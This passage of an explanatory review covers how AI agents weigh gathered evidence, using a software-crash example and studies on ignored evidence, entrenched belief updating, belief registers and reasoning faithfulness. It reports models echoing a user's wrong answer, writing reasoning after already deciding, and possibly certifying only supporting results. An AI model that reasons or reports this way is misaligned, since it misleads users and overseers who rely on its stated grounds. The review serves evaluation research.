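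Missing responses can also distort the comparison if they are more common in one version than in the other. Fable 5 returned nothing in 63 of its 200 runs without a seed and in 31 of its 200 runs with the wrong seed. Depending on how those runs would have ended, the wrong seed could have raised its accuracy by as much as 30 points or lowered it by as much as 17. Haiku 4.5 had only three missing responses, so the possible range is much narrower, a loss of between 14.5 and 16 points.

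## Does the agent use the opposing evidence it has gathered?

Suppose that in another run of the crash case, the agent opens five documents with evidence that the update caused the rise in crashes and five with evidence against it, then blames the update. Its reading was balanced, but its answer may not have depended on the five opposing documents. The agent may have settled on its answer before opening them, or read them and never come back to them. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, MiniMax M2.5 often gave the user's wrong answer after opening evidence for the right one.

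If the agent used an opposing document, it might have become less confident in its belief, say going from 80 percent to 60. It might also have changed its next step. For example, after reading that crashes rose on machines without the update, it might have looked for something else those machines had in common. Or it might have kept its view and given a reason for rejecting the document, such as that the crash data came from a single office with faulty power. Rejection can be sound, since some opposing evidence is poor. But it is the weakest sign that the agent used the document, because an agent that has already settled on a conclusion can find fault with almost any document.

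### How often do agents leave evidence unused?

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked through the records of agents doing scientific tasks for signs that the agents used the evidence they had gathered. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, which ranged from running molecular simulations to working out which metal ions a solution contains. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

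The researchers then analysed the reasoning in 626 records. Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each record as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgment (an interpretation of a result), an update or a commitment to an answer. It then joined related steps with arrows to form a graph. An arrow leads from a test to its result, and from a result to any judgment or hypothesis that draws on it. If no arrow leads from a result, the agent apparently gathered that evidence but didn't use it.

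In the crash case, the agent might hypothesise that the update caused the crashes, check a machine without the update, and find that crashes rose there too. If it then proposes the graphics driver as the cause instead, the graph contains a revision after a refutation. The graph contains ignored evidence if the agent moves on to the release notes and never mentions that machine again.

Agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26 percent. They ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 percent. The table gives the figures for each model.

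| Pattern in the record | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The 68 percent includes cases where an agent overlooks evidence for its own hypothesis as well as evidence against it, so it is not a rate of confirmation bias. Confirmation bias would mean overlooking opposing results more often than supporting ones. The graphs can't easily show this, because an ignored result has no arrow showing whether it supports or opposes the hypothesis.

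The rate of ignored evidence is the fraction of records in which the agent ignored at least one piece of evidence, not the fraction of all evidence that agents ignored. Longer records are therefore more likely to count. If an agent ignored one result in ten at random, 41 percent of its records with five results would contain an ignored result, as would 88 percent of its records with 20 results. Sonnet 4.5 made more tool calls than the other models, which may partly explain why it has the highest rates of both ignored evidence and revision.

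The labelling rules probably also push the figure up. Every tool output counts as evidence, including that of a routine operation such as copying a file, which an agent has no reason to discuss. This may help explain why the rate was 82 percent in domains where the agent mostly follows a procedure and 60 percent in domains where it must test hypotheses. The researchers also told the labelling model to add an arrow only where the text explicitly supported one, so an agent that took a result into account without saying so would appear to have ignored it.

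Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 records and agreed with 95.7 percent of them, which supports the labels the model made. But the experts seem to have judged existing labels rather than looked for missing ones, and evidence counts as ignored when arrows are missing.

The 26 percent is also hard to read as a failure rate, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The rate of unresolved contradictions is more relevant. In 8 to 24 percent of records, depending on the model, a result or a judgment contradicted the hypothesis, and the agent neither revised the hypothesis nor proposed an alternative. In some of these cases the agent may have been right to reject a bad measurement, but this rate is still much more relevant to the crash case than the 68 percent is.

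### Can one predict which way a belief will move?

Another approach is to follow the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the update is at fault, and is about to read a log from machines without the update. If the update is at fault, the chance that the log shows no rise in crashes is 80 percent. If it isn't, the chance is 30 percent. The agent should therefore expect a log with no rise

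0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 percent of the time

Bayes' theorem then determines how far each result should move the agent's belief. The table compares an agent that follows the theorem with two that don't.

| What the log shows | How often | Rational agent | Entrenched agent | Timid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rise (supports the hypothesis) | 60% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| A rise (opposes it) | 40% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
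| Average belief afterwards | | 60% | 68% | 60% |

The rational agent's confidence after reading the log equals, on average, its confidence beforehand, because if it expected to be 68 percent confident afterwards, it would already have reason to be 68 percent confident now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The entrenched agent updates fully when the log supports its hypothesis but only a third as far as it should when the log opposes it, so we can predict that its confidence will grow.

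A single run can't reveal this, because a rational agent's belief also rises to 80 percent most of the time. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore combine many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = slope × belief before + constant

The score is the slope of the change in belief against the starting belief. If an agent that starts at 80 percent ends at 83 on average, and one that starts at 20 percent ends at 17, the changes differ by 6 points and the starting beliefs by 60, so the slope is 0.1. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, while a negative one indicates that beliefs tend to swing back from wherever they started.

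He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. The models reasoned step by step, and a judge model (GPT-4o) gave a probability after each step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt, averaging 0.037 per step for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero.

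On the forecasting questions, set-ups with slopes further from zero made less accurate predictions. Those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse than answering "50 percent" every time. He et al. could not show the same relation for the paper decisions, which they suggest is because acceptance is too noisy a standard of truth.

As a check, they told some models to emphasise only arguments for their existing belief, which ought to raise the slope. On the forecasting questions, the average slope rose from 0.031 without the prompt to 0.062. But on the paper decisions it fell from 0.086 to about zero, and all three negative slopes came from paper decisions made with this prompt. A model given this instruction may express an extreme view at once and have no room to move further, in which case the score would miss the most stubborn reasoning.

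It's also unclear whether the score describes the model's belief or the judge's. The researchers asked the judge for its own assessment as an independent observer of the reasoning, so a positive slope could mean that the model wrote increasingly one-sided arguments and that these persuaded the judge. That would still be a problem for someone who relies on the text, but the slope wouldn't quite measure what the model believed.

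In this study, He and colleagues tested how models reason about information they already have. Most importantly for agents, the models did not search for anything, and the researchers left how models respond to newly found evidence for future work.

### When new results arrive

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to models that do receive new evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find the best chemical recipe or protein, saw the results and chose again. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each ingredient being part of the best recipe.

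The researchers first had to correct a flaw in the score. If the judge reads the starting belief too high, the belief will appear to fall afterwards even if it never moved. Suppose a rational agent's starting beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the judge's readings contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured slope will then average

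-0.1² / (0.3² + 0.1²) = -0.1

although the true slope is zero. Errors of this kind make slopes too low, so they can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden some entrenchment.

After the correction, Akke and colleagues still found negative slopes for every model. The models overreacted to new results rather than sticking to their first ideas, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because He and colleagues' models had little to respond to except their own arguments, while Akke and colleagues' models received fresh measurements in every round. An agent that reads documents probably falls in between, since a document is new evidence but is easier to dispute than a measurement.

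Even after their beliefs changed, however, the models kept proposing experiments close to those they had already run. They explored more widely when Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results from the prompt and let them consult those results only through a statistical tool. An agent can thus respond strongly to each result and still gather its next evidence from a narrow area.

An agent can also pass the martingale test while updating too little. An agent that never changes its mind has a slope of exactly zero and passes. The timid agent in the table also passes on this log, although it moves only half as far as it should in either direction. The test detects lopsided updating, but this question also requires checking whether the agent updated enough.

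When researchers know how probable each observation was, they can compare each change in an agent's beliefs with the correct one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does this for games with hidden information by correlating models' belief changes with those that Bayes' theorem prescribes. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed the theorem much more closely than their stated beliefs did. Their updating got worse as the games went on, which is a concern for agents that carry out long searches.

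### Agents that keep a record of their beliefs

An evaluator has less to infer if the agent writes down its confidence and the evidence behind each change. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a system that records both. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability. Whenever it attaches a piece of evidence, it states a new probability and a reason, and the system keeps every entry. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

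Takahara and Mizoguchi ran GPT-5.5 with this protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favours. Many beliefs reversed. Belief in one hypothesis about the arrangement of metal atoms rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, while belief in a textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported, and none of them ended below 0.5.

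Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent's high starting beliefs in some hypotheses were justified, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. The first reading has some support. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones, and the hypotheses it merged had usually survived tests already.

If a starting belief of 0.8 is accurate, one in five hypotheses that start at that level should turn out false. The chance that all of them are true is 33 percent for five independent hypotheses and about 3.5 percent for 15. A long unbroken run of successes would suggest either that the starting beliefs were too low or that the tests were too easy to pass. Merged hypotheses tend to be right or wrong together because they share parents, so an unbroken run among them is less surprising. An evaluator could tell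 which explanation is right by planting a false hypothesis with a starting belief of 0.85 and checking whether the agent's own tests lower that belief.

The record also depends on the agent's honesty and competence, because results from simulations and analyses can change a belief only if the agent certifies them as trustworthy. An agent that readily certified supporting results and found faults in opposing ones would produce a record that looked sound even though the investigation was biased. A simple check would be to compare how often the agent certifies each kind of result, though the rates might also differ because the results differ in quality.

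*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a partial remedy. In one version of its forecasting agent, a language model estimates the likelihood ratio of each batch of search results, and the new probability is then calculated with Bayes' theorem. The model is given a summary of the earlier evidence but not the current probability, so that probability can't directly influence its estimate. The summary could still reveal which outcome the earlier evidence favors.

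*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EpiCompass, a system that classifies evidence itself instead of leaving this to the agent. Its agents try to discover hidden laws, such as an altered law of gravity, and write each hypothesis as a formula. The system runs every formula on every experiment so far and labels the result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The agent sees these labels when it divides its belief among the hypotheses, and it must review the whole record before it submits a final answer.

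Yu and colleagues counted how often an agent recognised a conflict with its hypothesis but failed to revise its belief. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, this happened in about 38 of 243 runs (15.7 percent) by an ordinary agent and about 23 (9.5 percent) with EpiCompass. Ríos-García and colleagues had earlier compared two kinds of software around a model, which differ mainly in how the model calls its tools, and concluded that changing such software can't repair the model's reasoning. Their comparison provides little information about software designed to confront a model with conflicting evidence.

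An agent could also keep a neat record of its beliefs that has no influence on its answer. To test this, Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates and kept the rest of the system. Accuracy fell from 79.0 to 67.9 percent on a set of chemistry problems, and from 60.9 to 57.7 percent on the physical laws. The error hardly changed on a third set, which involves predicting how particles move. These results suggest that the agent used its recorded beliefs, at least for the chemistry problems.

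### Does written reasoning give the real grounds?

Most agents keep no such register, so an evaluator has to rely on the reasoning they write as they work. In the crash case, the agent might write, "The logs are incomplete, so I will give them little weight." That may be why it rejected them, or it may have already decided that the update caused the crash.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes write reasoning after they have in effect decided on an answer. They trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared them with a monitor that reads only the text. On easy questions that mostly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor could. Stopping the model once a probe was confident cut its output by up to 80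 percent with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions the cut was at most 30 percent, which suggests that more of the reasoning there contributed to the answer.

However, the models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in belief. If an agent reads an opposing log and writes "wait, that doesn't fit", this is probably fairly good evidence that the log affected it. A paragraph that acknowledges the log and moves on is weaker evidence. Neither model was searching for documents in these tests, so the pattern may differ in agents that are.

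An agent may also write "I should look for evidence against this," mean it, and then search in the same place as before. In Akke and colleagues' experiments, 92 percent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned exploring, but models that expressed a stronger intention to explore did not choose more novel experiments unless they had a tool that showed them where the uncertainty lay.

Studies of whether reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what really influenced the answer, must classify the text in some way. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the results are sensitive to the choice of classifier, so a single published rate deserves some caution. It also matters whether one checks the model's private reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two can diverge, and a user often sees only the answer.

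An evaluator can avoid relying on the agent's account by changing the evidence. In the crash case, the evaluator could delete the five opposing documents from what the agent has read, have it answer again several times, and compare its confidence with and without them. If the agent was 60 percent confident with them, and the documents are independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, deleting them should raise its confidence to about 98 percent. If its confidence stays near 60 percent, it was hardly using them. The evaluator should delete all five together, because removing one of several documents that make the same point may change nothing even if the agent relied on that point. Comparing confidence is better than comparing answers, since an agent with strong evidence on the other side could reasonably give the same answer with or without the documents.

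An evaluator can also test the reason an agent gives for rejecting opposing evidence. If the agent dismissed a log because it covered only one office, the evaluator can give it another log that also covers only one office but supports the update. If the agent rejects this log too, it was applying the same standard to both. If it accepts the log without comment, the missing offices were probably not why it rejected the first one.
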